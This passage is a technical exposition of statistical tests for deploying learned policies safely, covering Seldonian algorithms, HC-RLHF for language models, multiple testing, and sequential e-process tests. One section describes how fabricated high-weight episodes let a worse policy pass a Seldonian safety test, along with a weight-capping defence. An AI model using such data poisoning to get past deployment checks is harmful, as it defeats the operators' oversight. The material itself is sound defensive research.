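This advantage over a fixed estimate shrinks as the weights grow, because taking the difference amounts to subtracting 1 from each weight, which barely changes a weight of 357. If the two estimates come from separate sets of episodes, no errors cancel. Testing the difference still needs less data than using separate intervals, because two independent estimates rarely have their worst errors at the same time. When the estimates are equally noisy, it needs half as much, and separate 95% bounds would adopt an equally good policy about 1% of the time, far below the 10% the guarantee permits. Using a fixed estimate would pass more candidates than either method, but with the 12% error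 rate above.

Sawarni and colleagues test the difference between the learned policy and the default when there are two treatments to choose from. A patient for whom both policies recommend the same treatment contributes exactly zero to the difference, so the noise in that patient's outcome doesn't affect it.

*Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N answers to a prompt and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. A larger N always raises the winning score, but the score is an imperfect guide to correctness. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share of correct answers peaked and then fell as N grew. For each N, the researchers therefore compute a lower bound on the improvement over a single answer, and they choose the N with the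 highest bound. If no bound is above zero, they fall back to N = 1.

The importance weights here are unusually easy to work with because they never exceed N and can be computed without knowing the probability of any particular answer. If an answer outscores a fraction F of the model's other answers, and ties are negligible, best-of-N makes it N × F^(N−1) times as likely, and that factor is its weight. The guarantee against harm is asymptotic, meaning it becomes accurate as the data grow.

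### Testing for harm instead of reward

The same test can limit anything that the operators can measure. In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, defined a class of algorithms that they called Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a function g that is positive when a solution behaves unacceptably, and the algorithm must satisfy

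Pr( g(solution) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

In reinforcement learning, the user writes a second return r′ that records only the harm. For the robot, r′ could be −1 for a delivery in which it scratches a car and 0 for any other. Then

g(π) = E[r′ under the baseline] − E[r′ under π]

is positive exactly when the new policy scratches more cars. The user needs to be able to recognize a scratch but doesn't need to know which policies cause them. A user can add several such constraints, each with its own δ.

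There are two objections to the seemingly simpler approach of subtracting a large penalty from the reward for every scratch. Nobody knows how large the penalty should be, and an algorithm working from limited data can return a policy that does worse than the default even on the penalized reward.

Both the objection and the remedy show up in the paper's diabetes experiment. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and a standard formula sets the dose:

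dose = (blood sugar − target)/CF + carbohydrates/CR

CF and CR are settings that doctors must tune for each patient. If CR is too low, the doses are too large, and blood sugar can fall dangerously. The researchers used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. The baseline policy picked a random pair of settings each simulated day from a doctor's initial range. The 27 candidates were ranges a quarter of the size of the original.

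In this design, the settings stay the same all day, so each day has a single ratio instead of the long product of ratios that makes importance sampling so noisy. The basic estimate for a candidate is therefore the average over the days whose settings fell within its range. The researchers reduced the noise further with an approximate model of the patient.

They also didn't need to split the data, because there were few candidates and all were fixed in advance. They computed a lower bound on r′ for each candidate and an upper bound for the baseline, allowing each of the 28 bounds an error probability of 0.05/28 (the next section covers such corrections). The algorithm then chose the candidate with the highest estimated overall return among those whose lower bound was above the baseline's upper bound.

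The comparison algorithm picked the candidate with the best estimated return and had no constraint. That return already penalized low blood sugar, yet with little data the unconstrained algorithm often chose settings that made low blood sugar worse. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It began to propose changes after about a month of data and always proposed one after about five months. This is better evidence than the mountain car result, because the unconstrained algorithm's failures show that there were harmful candidates for the test to reject. The test also caused little unnecessary delay, since the unconstrained algorithm became reliably safe at around 75 days, about when the Seldonian algorithm began to propose changes frequently.

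However, time spent with high blood sugar often rose, because the constraint covered only low blood sugar and, for this simulated patient, reducing one tended to increase the other. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a constraint on high blood sugar instead, the algorithm satisfied that one. A Seldonian guarantee covers only the harms that someone has defined. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle, not as a treatment ready for patients.

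According to Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*, which also provides free software, later work has extended these guarantees to changing environments and to training data that an attacker has corrupted, and has produced machine-checked proofs for some of the algorithms. *SNPL* (2025) describes a method for companies that want to improve one measure without damaging several others. It first narrows the list of policies in a way that depends only weakly on the data, so it can reuse the same data for the bounds after a correction. It then returns the policy with the best estimate on the main measure among those whose lower bounds are all above zero, or keeps the baseline if no policy qualifies.

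### A harm test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses the Seldonian design to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, trains two such models on separate judgments. The reward model scores how helpful an answer is, and the cost model scores how harmful it is. A language model is acceptable if its average cost is no higher than a threshold τ.

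The method has the same three parts as the 2015 algorithm: a data split, a search that anticipates the test, and a single test. During training, the language model has to satisfy

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

where K is deliberately larger than the test requires. The 2015 algorithm predicts the bound as it stands. HC-RLHF doubles the margin expected in the test and adds another for the noise in each training batch, to compensate for the optimism that comes from searching. The trained model then answers a held-out set of prompts, and it passes if the t-based upper bound on its average cost is at most τ. If it fails, the developers can go back to the model they started from.

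This test doesn't use importance weights, because a language model can answer the test prompts without any user seeing the results, which lets the developers measure the candidate directly. This makes the test far more precise than one for a robot or a hospital, but it is possible only because a cost model scores the answers for harm, in place of the people who might be harmed. If the cost model misses a kind of harmful answer, the test misses it too. The limit also applies to the average cost, so many very mild answers can offset a few terrible ones.

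The null hypothesis also differs, because the test compares the candidate with τ rather than with the starting model. Since τ is a chosen number, it has no sampling error, but if it is lenient, a candidate more harmful than the starting model can pass. The proof assumes that returning "No Solution Found" is safe.

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model 30 times, using 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the test, and none exceeded the harm limit on a large held-out dataset. Thirty trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9.5%, barely below the permitted 10%. The results suggest that the cautious training works, but because the test rejected no candidates, they provide no evidence that it would catch a harmful model.

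A second experiment used a model with 3 billion parameters, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 test examples. The researchers tried five thresholds from 0 down to −12, once each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the extra margin or the final test, missed the two strictest. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts and judged HC-RLHF more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30. These results depend on users sending the same kinds of prompts as in training, and the paper acknowledges that people trying to get harmful answers will not.

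### Checking the data before the performance

All of these tests produce an answer even when the records contain almost nothing about the candidate. Steier therefore proposes a gate with two stages, which checks the data before it checks the policy. The coverage stage requires three things at every time step:

- an effective sample size of at least 200
- a 99th-percentile importance weight of at most 30
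- a 95th-percentile leverage score of at most 0.5

A leverage score measures how much a fitted value depends on a single record, so a score near 1 means that the value depends almost entirely on that record. If the data fail any of these checks, the operators should collect more data before considering deployment. If the data pass, the second stage computes an upper bound on how far the policy falls short of the best possible one, and permits deployment if this bound is within a chosen tolerance.

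Steier's example uses a 10 × 10 grid and 5,000 episodes from a policy that moves at random. The effective sample size is 74, the weight is 115 and the leverage score is 0.81, so all three checks fail. After 200 more episodes, the figures are 312, 21 and 0.42, and all three checks pass. The shortfall is at most 0.12, which is within the tolerance of 0.15, so the policy passes the gate.

The 200 episodes in the example came from running the untested policy itself, with some random moves added. This is harmless on a grid, but in a hospital it would expose patients to an untested policy, which the test is supposed to prevent. The operators would have to begin with a mixture that stays close to the baseline.

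The second stage also compares the learned policy with the best possible policy, while the deployment test compares it with the baseline. If the best possible policy for the robot scored 0.70, a learned policy that scored 0.56 would be within 0.15 of it and could pass, even though the baseline scores 0.60. For a fallback scheme, it makes more sense to follow the coverage check with a lower bound on the difference between the learned policy's score and the baseline's.

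With that change, the coverage check cannot weaken the guarantee. A false deployment would require the candidate to pass both stages, which is no more likely than passing the deployment test alone, and that probability is at most δ. The only errors the check can add are missed improvements. How many it adds is unknown, since Steier describes the thresholds as practical defaults and lists control of the coverage check's own error rates as an open problem. The guarantee also covers only a single attempt, not the repeated testing that occurs when operators fail the check, collect more data and try again.

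## Error rates, sample sizes and many candidates

The permitted error rate δ limits how often a candidate that is no better than the baseline passes the test. Operators usually want to know the probability that a policy that passed is no better than the baseline, which also depends on what fraction of the candidates were better than it.

### What δ promises

Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidate policies, and 100 of them are truly better than the baseline. With δ = 0.05 and a power of 80%, the tests pass 80 of the better policies and up to 45 of the other 900. As many as 36% of the adopted policies are then no better than the baseline, even though every test worked as specified. If 500 of the candidates are better, the same tests pass 400 of them and at most 25 of the others, so that share is at most about 6%.

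In general, if q is the share of candidates that are no better than the baseline, the share of adopted policies that are no better is at most

δq / (δq + power × (1 − q))

*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) applies this formula to experiments that show two versions of a web page to random groups of visitors. Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix have reported that only about 10% of their ideas are real improvements. At that rate, with a threshold of 0.025, 22% of the apparent improvements would be false if the power were 80%, and 52.9% if it were 20%. Low power therefore makes adopted policies less trustworthy as well as causing missed improvements, because fewer good policies pass the test while just as many bad ones do. In simulations for *Ranking by Lifts* (2024), where 80% of the effects were null, up to half of the discoveries were false at an uncorrected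 5% level. The formula gives exactly half when the power is 20%.

A company with a long record of tests can estimate q from its pass rate. Kohavi suggests

q = (power − pass rate) / (power − δ)

In the first example, 125 of the 1,000 candidates pass, so the formula correctly gives q = (0.8 − 0.125)/(0.8 − 0.05) = 0.9. The company would have to lower δ to about 0.005 to reduce the share of bad policies among those it adopts to 5%. The robot's operators have tested only a few candidates, so they would have to guess q.

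### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose the robot's operators run both policies on n comparable deliveries and average the differences in score. The average has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single difference. The test adopts the learned policy if the average exceeds

z_δ × σ/√n

where z_δ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ, or 1.645 for 5%. If the true gain is Δ, the average varies around Δ. To pass with the required power, Δ must lie above the threshold by a further z_power × σ/√n, where z_power is 0.84 for a power of 80% and 1.28 for 90%. So Δ = (z_δ + z_power) × σ/√n, and solving for n gives

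n = ((z_δ + z_power) × σ / Δ)²

For the robot, σ = 0.5 and Δ = 0.05, so 80% power takes 619 pairs of deliveries. The requirement changes as follows:

| Test, with δ = 5% overall | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| One candidate, gain of 0.05, power 80% | 619 |
| The same with power 90% | 857 |
| The same as the first row with a gain of 0.025 | 2,474 |
| Gain of 0.05, power 80%, 20 candidates at δ/20 each | 1,332 per candidate |
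| Gain of 0.05, power 80%, 100 candidates at δ/100 each | 1,708 per candidate |

Halving the gain quadruples the number of pairs needed, and halving the noise divides it by four. Dividing δ among many candidates increases the number comparatively little.

Before they see the data, the operators should set Δ to the smallest gain worth having. The observed gain is a poor substitute, because in a small test only lucky results pass. With 100 pairs, the robot's learned policy passes only if its average observed gain exceeds 0.082. In the tests it passes, the observed gain averages about 0.11, more than twice the true gain.

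Kohavi and colleagues describe a website experiment with 157 visitors that appeared to raise the share of visitors who took the desired action by 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. The experiment had about 3% power to detect a 10% increase, which is a large effect for a website. Reaching 80% power would have required 41,642 visitors for each version of the page. They calculate a 63% chance that the result was a false positive, even if a third of such ideas work.

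Researchers who compare learning algorithms do the same calculation, which *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains. Their unit is a whole training run, because two runs of one algorithm can produce quite different policies. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) used 192 runs each of two algorithms on a simulated running task. The algorithms' average results differed by 0.93 standard deviations, so 10 to 15 runs were enough for 80% power. The robot's gain is only 0.1 standard deviations, so its test needs 619 pairs. Those pairs test one trained policy and not the method that produced it, so if the operators retrain, the new policy needs a new test.

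Tests on off-policy data need more episodes because reweighting increases σ but leaves Δ unchanged. In the earlier ten-step example, the learned policy scores 0.65 against a fixed target of 0.60, and the importance weights alone raise σ to about 7.7. The formula then gives a required sample size of about 146,000 episodes.

Exact bounds need even more. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) selects among k candidates with an exact bound, and proves that with high probability it will adopt an improvement of size Δ once the number of episodes exceeds roughly

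256 × B² × ln(8k/δ) / Δ²

where B limits the size of the importance weights. Doubling B quadruples this number, while going from one candidate to twenty raises it by only 59%. The result is a worst-case guarantee, so many tasks should need far less data, but it shows again that large weights cost more than a long list of candidates.

### Testing many candidates

If operators test twenty candidates, each at 5% and on independent data, and all are exactly as good as the baseline, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Choosing the candidate with the best estimate, without a test, can be even worse. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation in which every alternative was worse than the baseline and this rule adopted a worse policy more than 80% of the time.

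Holding back data for a single test, as the 2015 algorithm does, lets that test use the full δ. But the candidate to test is chosen using the small training set, and if that choice is poor, better candidates are never tested.

**The Bonferroni correction** tests each of k candidates at δ/k. The chance that at least one bad candidate passes is at most the sum of the individual chances, so it is at most δ however the candidates are related. Sawarni and colleagues use it for candidates that differ in how readily they hand cases back to the baseline. With on-policy data, every candidate has to make its own deliveries, so twenty candidates need 26,640 pairs in total, whereas with off-policy data, one set of records can be used to test them all.

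The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false pass. The usual alternative is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among those that pass. According to *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026), limiting the false discovery rate suits a large portfolio of experiments, where the gains from many real discoveries offset the errors, while Bonferroni suits decisions in which each false positive causes a specific and serious error. Choosing the single policy that a robot will run is a decision of the second kind.

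For models that developers retrain regularly, *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) proposes a limit on the expected number of updates that are worse than the policy they replace. Bonferroni also keeps the expected number of bad policies that pass at or below δ, because the tests' error rates add up to at most δ. But this method lets the user choose a higher limit and divide it unevenly over a planned schedule. Clear improvements allow earlier and more frequent updates, while noisy ones require longer waits or a larger share of the limit. The method estimates these risks from past training runs, so the limit is reliable only to the extent that future runs resemble past ones.

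**Exploiting correlation** recovers some of the power that Bonferroni loses when candidates are similar. If twenty policies are nearly identical, their estimates are too high or too low together, so twenty tests carry little more risk than one. Suppose the estimates for the robot's twenty candidates all have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The threshold that keeps the overall error rate at 5% is then about 2.17 standard errors instead of Bonferroni's 2.81, and each candidate needs about 910 pairs instead of 1,332.

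Cho and colleagues use this idea for policies that treat everyone whose score is above a cutoff. Policies with neighboring cutoffs treat nearly the same people, so their estimates are highly correlated. CSPI-MT works as follows:

1. On 20% of the data, estimate each cutoff's gain over the baseline and its chance of passing the test.
2. Start a shortlist with the cutoff most likely to pass. Consider cutoffs with larger estimated gains, the most closely correlated first, and add each one only if every policy on the list would still be expected to pass.
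3. On the other 80%, estimate how the errors of the shortlisted policies vary together. Simulate 10,000 sets of such errors to find the threshold that keeps the overall error rate at δ.
4. Among the policies that pass, adopt the one with the highest estimated gain. If none passes, keep the baseline.

The researchers tested the method on two synthetic datasets and on data from 33,797 unemployed people in France who had been assigned to public or private job counseling in an experiment. At a 5% error rate, CSPI-MT found an improvement more than twice as often as the 2015 algorithm's t-test on the synthetic data, and 50% more often on the French data. In the simulation where every change was harmful, its error rate stayed below the specified level.

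Most of this gain probably doesn't come from testing several candidates, because a simpler version, CSPI, tests only one and also more than doubled the pass rate on the synthetic data. Both versions use a doubly robust estimate, which is less noisy than the importance sampling in the 2015 algorithm. On the synthetic data, the researchers also gave the estimator the right kind of outcome model, which real users can't count on having. Testing several cutoffs helped most on the synthetic dataset where the score was only loosely related to who benefited.

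*SNPL* adds random noise to each policy's lower bound and to the threshold when it draws up a shortlist, so changing one record barely affects which policies make the list. This avoids splitting the data, but the final bounds must use a stricter error level, about 0.08 instead of 0.1 with the settings in the experiments. They also need a correction for the number of policies on the shortlist, but not for every policy considered.

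The main experiment used data from a company that wanted to send text messages to the right users. There were 2,949 candidate policies and about 13,000 records for choosing and testing them. A test had to show that a new policy would not reduce user retention or raise messaging costs by more than 50%. With approximate bounds and 1,000 records, SNPL found an acceptable policy about 50% more often than the best competing method. With exact bounds and 8,000 records, it did so 300% more often. At 12,000 records, SNPL succeeded in 99% of runs, while neither data splitting nor Bonferroni exceeded 34%.

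These results apply to weak signals. On synthetic data with clearer differences between 2,500 policies, SNPL found an improvement in only 20% of runs, compared with 54% for Bonferroni and 51% for the best form of data splitting. In that setting, the noise and the stricter error level lose more power than they gain. Neither SNPL nor data splitting is always better, so operators can simulate their own task beforehand to see which has more power.

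The error rate reported in the SNPL experiments is the share of adopted policies that broke a constraint, whereas δ limits the share of all runs in which such a policy is adopted. For one form of data splitting with 500 records or fewer, the reported rate reached 44%. This can be consistent with the permitted 10%, because if the method adopted a policy in only one run out of ten, it would adopt a bad one in 4.4% of runs.

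### Requiring power as well

Limiting false deployments does not ensure that a test can identify better policies. With δ = 0.05, operators could meet the limit by rolling a twenty-sided die and adopting the candidate only when it lands on 1. This rule would adopt a policy no better than the baseline 5% of the time, as the limit permits, but it would also adopt a much better policy only 5% of the time.

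Bonacorsi (2026), in *Certified Alpha Capacity*, points out that a power requirement above δ rules out this lottery, because the decision then has to depend on evidence. The paper is about trading signals, patterns that predict investment returns but fade over time. It measures evidence by adding up (Δ/σ)² over the observations. In a model with normally distributed noise, no test can meet both targets until this sum reaches

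(z_δ + z_power)²

which is 8.56 for δ = 5% and a power of 90%. Each pair of robot deliveries contributes (0.05/0.5)² = 0.01, so the test needs 857 pairs, as in the table. At ten pairs a day, that takes 86 days.

If the advantage shrinks while the test is running, later observations add less to the sum, which may never reach 8.56. Suppose the robot's advantage halves after every h pairs. The sum can then never exceed about 0.01 × h/(2 ln 2), so h must be at least 1,187 pairs, or about four months at ten pairs a day. If the advantage fades faster than that, no sample size will give the required error rates.

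Bonacorsi's examples use the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's average return divided by its standard deviation. A signal with an initial annual Sharpe ratio of 2 must have a half-life of at least 2.97 years. With a Bonferroni correction, the minimum rises to 7.24 years for 100 candidates and 9.27 years for 1,000. A signal that only just meets the minimum has nothing left to gain after the test, because the test needs all the evidence the signal will ever provide. If the half-life is slightly longer, a test that also allows an earlier decision can preserve some of the signal's value. The calculation assumes that the pattern of decay is known, so real signals may need longer half-lives.

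Operators can do this calculation before collecting any data. If the minimum testing time is longer than the policy's likely useful life, they can look for a less noisy comparison, accept a higher δ if a false deployment would do little harm, or keep the baseline without running the test. Keeping the baseline gives up any reward the learned policy would have added.

### When the real error rate exceeds δ

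Colas and colleagues warn that a test's stated error rates can be inaccurate when its assumptions don't hold. One such assumption is that the average is close to normally distributed. The effect is often small. When *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* shifted the real results of its two algorithms so that neither was better, one version of the t-test produced slightly too many false positives. The risk is greater with small samples or extreme importance weights. This problem shrinks as data accumulate, unlike the ones below.

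**Dependent observations** contain less information than the same number of independent ones. Suppose the robot makes ten pairs of deliveries a day and the differences within a day have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they share the same weather. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what it would be if the differences were independent. If the learned policy is only as good as the default, a nominal 5% test that assumes independence would lead the operators to adopt it about 12% of the time. They can correct this by using each day's average difference as one observation. Policies can also affect each other's results, for example if a robot under one policy blocks the path of a robot under the other. Cho and colleagues assume that such interference doesn't occur.

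**Confounded data** are worse, because more records make the error more likely. Suppose a dispatcher sent the robot through the park only on dry days and nobody recorded the weather. The park would then look better than it is. Suppose this bias adds 0.02 to the estimated gain of a policy that is no better than the baseline, and the noise per record has a standard deviation of 0.5. The policy then passes a 5% test 26% of the time with 619 records and 99% of the time with 10,000, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. Random assignment prevents this bias, so the experimental data behind CSPI-MT and SNPL are a more favorable case than hospital records.

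Corrupted data can also break the guarantee. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) added fabricated episodes to sets of 1,500 real ones from a small grid task and a diabetes simulator. Each fabricated episode had the highest possible return and importance weight. With weighted importance sampling, one fabricated episode was enough for a worse policy to pass the test. That episode takes nearly all of the weight, so the estimate jumps to almost 1, the highest possible return. Weighted importance sampling also makes the weighted returns depend on each other, so the usual proof of the bound fails even without corruption.

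Ordinary importance sampling withstood 48 fabricated episodes and failed at 49, or 3.2% of the data. But this isn't real robustness. The margin in the test's Hoeffding bound is proportional to the largest possible weight. Each fabricated episode raises the average in proportion to the same weight, so the weight cancels and the attack succeeds at about the point where

k/(n + k) > √(ln(1/δ) / (2(n + k)))

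With n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, this first happens at k = 49 for every task. Before that, the margin is so large that good policies would have little chance of passing either.

Ozisik and Thomas's remedy, Panacea, caps the importance weights at a level that depends on the maximum number of corrupt episodes, which the user must set in advance. In the diabetes simulator with weighted importance sampling, its strictest setting raised the number of corrupt episodes needed to defeat the test from 1 to 65. However, lower caps make it harder for good policies to pass.

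## Testing again and again as data arrive

The error rates given so far hold for a test that operators run once, after a number of episodes they chose beforehand. Suppose the robot's operators plan 619 pairs of deliveries. They will be tempted to deploy the learned policy early if it is far ahead after 300 pairs, or to collect another 100 pairs if it narrowly misses the threshold after 619. In both cases the results help determine the sample size, which raises the risk of a false deployment above δ.

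### Looking again at one candidate

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) shows how fast this risk grows. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and researchers apply a two-sided 5% test to the accumulating data at equally spaced points:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one significant difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
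| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Ten independent tests would give 40%. The figure here is lower because, as *Sequential Analysis* explains, the second look combines the new data with the data from the first, so the results tend to agree. The deployment test checks only for differences in the candidate's favor, which halves both these rates and the rate the operators intended. Over ten looks, they would get almost 10% instead of 2.5%.

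If the test is repeated without limit, a false alarm is certain. When the two policies perform equally well, the sum of the differences after n pairs is typically about σ√n from zero. The test's threshold for the sum, 1.96σ√n, grows at the same rate, so random variation eventually carries the sum past it.

Medical statisticians dealt with this by using a stricter significance level at each look. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that testing at the 1.07% level at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. A Bonferroni correction would require 0.5% per look, because it ignores the overlap between looks. But McPherson's method requires researchers to fix the number and timing of the looks in advance, so it doesn't help operators who want to check after every delivery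 with no fixed end.

### A succession of candidates

Operators who retrain every month face a different problem, because each month's test concerns a new policy. Even if they test each policy only once, on fresh data, the chance of wrongly choosing at least one over the default grows with each test.

Daedalus, the repeated version of the 2015 policy improvement algorithm, keeps a list of policies that have passed, which initially contains only the baseline. Each round works as follows:

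1. Run the listed policy with the highest estimated performance, and divide the new episodes between the training set and the test set.
2. Choose and test one candidate, as in the single-round algorithm.
3. If it passes and its estimate is higher than that of every listed policy, add it to the list and empty the test set. Otherwise keep the test episodes for the next round.

In the experiments, the level to beat stayed at the original baseline's estimated performance. The guarantee therefore covers only drops below the original baseline, so Daedalus could still replace its current policy with a slightly worse one.

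In any one round, a bad policy joins the list with probability at most δ. Thomas and colleagues wrote that the chance of at least one such error over k rounds is at most 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. The corrected bound adds the δ from each round, as the Bonferroni correction does.

With δ = 0.05, the original bound would limit the risk to 10% however long Daedalus ran. The corrected bound is 60% after a year of monthly tests and reaches 100%, which guarantees nothing, after 20 rounds. The true risk may well be lower. If the rounds were independent, the bound after k rounds would be 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, or 46% after twelve. But the rounds share training data, and Thomas leaves open whether this smaller bound holds.

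The experiments used a variant, Daedalus2, that never empties the test set. Later tests have more data, but those data have helped shape the candidate. Suppose the first test set contains many lucky trips through the park, so a policy that favors the park passes the test. That policy takes over and fills the training set with park trips. The next candidate is likely to favor the park too, and Daedalus2 tests it partly on the same lucky trips.

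Thomas and colleagues still recommend Daedalus2 because they expect this bias to be much smaller than the exact bound's safety margin. This argument is weaker for the bootstrap, whose margin is small. Daedalus2 produced the error rates below 0.6% on mountain car described earlier, so the bias did little harm there. But Daedalus2's guarantee requires the exact bound and holds only until the first change of policy.

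Repetition does help, because each improved policy collects data about the actions that good policies take. With 200 mountain car episodes, a single round using the t bound or the bootstrap reached an average score of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86.

### Dividing δ among the rounds

Operators can keep the total risk below δ by making each successive test stricter. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* trains a program to choose which language model works on a task next, and tests round k at level δ/2ᵏ. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, the levels never add up to more than δ, however many rounds are run. In each round, the method fixes its candidates before collecting validation episodes. If no lower bound on the improvement is positive, it keeps the current policy and stops.

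In 6,000 validation runs on small tasks where the true gains were known, the method never accepted a harmful update. The experiments with language models ran only one round, so they didn't test the schedule.

Halving δ each time soon makes the tests very demanding. An alternative is δ/[k(k + 1)], which also adds up to δ but shrinks more slowly. The table shows how many pairs of deliveries the robot's operators would need in a given round for 80% power, with δ = 0.05 and the usual gain of 0.05:

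| Round | Level with δ/2ᵏ | Pairs needed | Level with δ/[k(k + 1)] | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 785 | 0.025 | 785 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2,245 | 0.00045 | 1,730 |
| 20 | 0.00000005 | 3,815 | 0.00012 | 2,040 |

Halving is slightly more generous in rounds 2 to 4, so it suits operators who expect to find an improvement early or give up.

Fresh data alone are not enough. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) studies how to decide when a learned policy is ready to deploy, using a stream of data from another policy. In each round, the program collects 300 episodes, trains on 20 of them and uses the rest to compute a 95% bootstrap lower bound on the learned policy's performance. It deploys the learned policy once this bound exceeds the estimated performance of the policy that produced the data.

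On the mountain car task, weighted importance sampling never detected that the learned policy had become better. Two estimators that used a fitted model did detect it, one of them by the fourth round. But the program tests at the 5% level in every round. If ten successive candidates were exactly as good as the existing policy and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false deployment would be 40%. Dividing δ among the rounds would fix this but would delay deployment.

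### Evidence as a bet

Operators who want to look after every episode can use a test that works like a bet against the null hypothesis. They start with an imaginary stake of 1. After each pair of deliveries they subtract the baseline's score from the learned policy's, which gives a difference D between −1 and 1, and they multiply the stake by 1 + λD. After n pairs the stake is

Mₙ = (1 + λD₁)(1 + λD₂)…(1 + λDₙ)

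where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. They deploy the learned policy when the stake reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05.

If the learned policy is no better than the baseline, D averages zero or less, so a bet cannot increase the expected stake. Ville's inequality states that the probability of ever reaching 1/δ in such a game is at most δ. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the operators stop betting when the stake reaches 1/δ, or after N pairs if it hasn't. Stopping is the same as betting nothing from then on, so the expected final stake is still at most 1.
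2. The stake is never negative. If p is the probability that it reached 1/δ, the expected final stake is therefore at least p × 1/δ.
3. So p/δ ≤ 1, which means p ≤ δ. This holds for every N, so it holds however long the operators continue.

The stake is an example of an e-process. Clerico, Wegel and colleagues (2026), in *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing*, define this as a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value, if the null hypothesis is true, is at most 1 no matter when the operators choose to stop. The operators may change λ between results, as long as they set it before they see the next one.

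Suppose D is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and λ = 0.2. A win multiplies the stake by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8, so the logarithm of the stake grows on average by

0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.0201

per episode. To reach 20 it must grow by ln 20 ≈ 3.00, which takes about 149 episodes at this rate. A lucky run could get there after 17 straight wins, and an unlucky one takes much longer.

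The size of the bet matters a great deal. In this example, λ = 0.2 gives the fastest average growth, while λ = 0.1 would take about 199 episodes. With λ = 0.5, eight straight wins are enough to succeed, but the average growth is negative because each loss halves the stake. Bounds from Clerico and colleagues put the chance that such a bet ever succeeds between 44% and 49%, so operators who bet this much would miss the improvement more than half the time, however long they waited.

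For the robot, D has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and λ = 0.2 is again close to the best choice. By a normal approximation, the stake has a 50% chance of reaching 20 within about 470 pairs and an 80% chance within about 880. A single test needs 619 pairs for 80% power. So betting usually finishes sooner, but the operators must be prepared to continue for longer.

That trade is worthwhile only if deciding early has some value. Clerico and colleagues consider the case where any decision before a fixed deadline is equally good. In that case, if the observations are normally distributed, the most powerful e-process never stops early and amounts to the ordinary single test. When earlier decisions are worth more, the best bets are bolder, and the operators may have to accept less power.

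Betting tests can also be used on a succession of candidates. If candidate k is tested at level δ/2ᵏ, the stake in its test has to reach 2ᵏ/δ. With δ = 0.05, that is 40 for the first candidate and 80 for the second.

### Confidence sequences for off-policy data

Operators can also bet on recorded episodes. If a record made under the baseline has return R and importance weight w, then (w − 1)R is an unbiased estimate of the improvement when coverage is complete. This estimate can be very large but never falls below −1, so the stake can't become negative. In the earlier example with a single choice between road and park, it is 0.64 for a road trip and −0.24 for a park trip. If the stake grows at its average rate with λ = 0.9, it reaches 20 after about 28 records. Long episodes with extreme weights would require far more records, because most would shrink the stake a little and only a rare one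 would increase it much.

Researchers often present the result as a confidence sequence, a series of intervals updated after each episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true value at once. An ordinary confidence interval contains the true value with that probability only at a sample size fixed in advance. With a confidence sequence for the learned policy's improvement over the default, operators can deploy the learned policy the first time the interval's lower end rises above zero.

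*Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) constructs confidence sequences for contextual bandits, which have one decision per episode. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) allows the policy that collects the data to change as it learns. That policy must still have some chance of choosing any action the candidate might choose. This rules out algorithms that always choose the action with the highest upper confidence bound, because they don't choose actions at random.

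Molitor (2026), in *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, uses the 2022 construction to find the best of m policies. After t records, the main part of the margin below a policy's estimate is

√(2.13 ℓV) / t, with ℓ = 2 ln(ln V + 1) + ln(1.65/δ)

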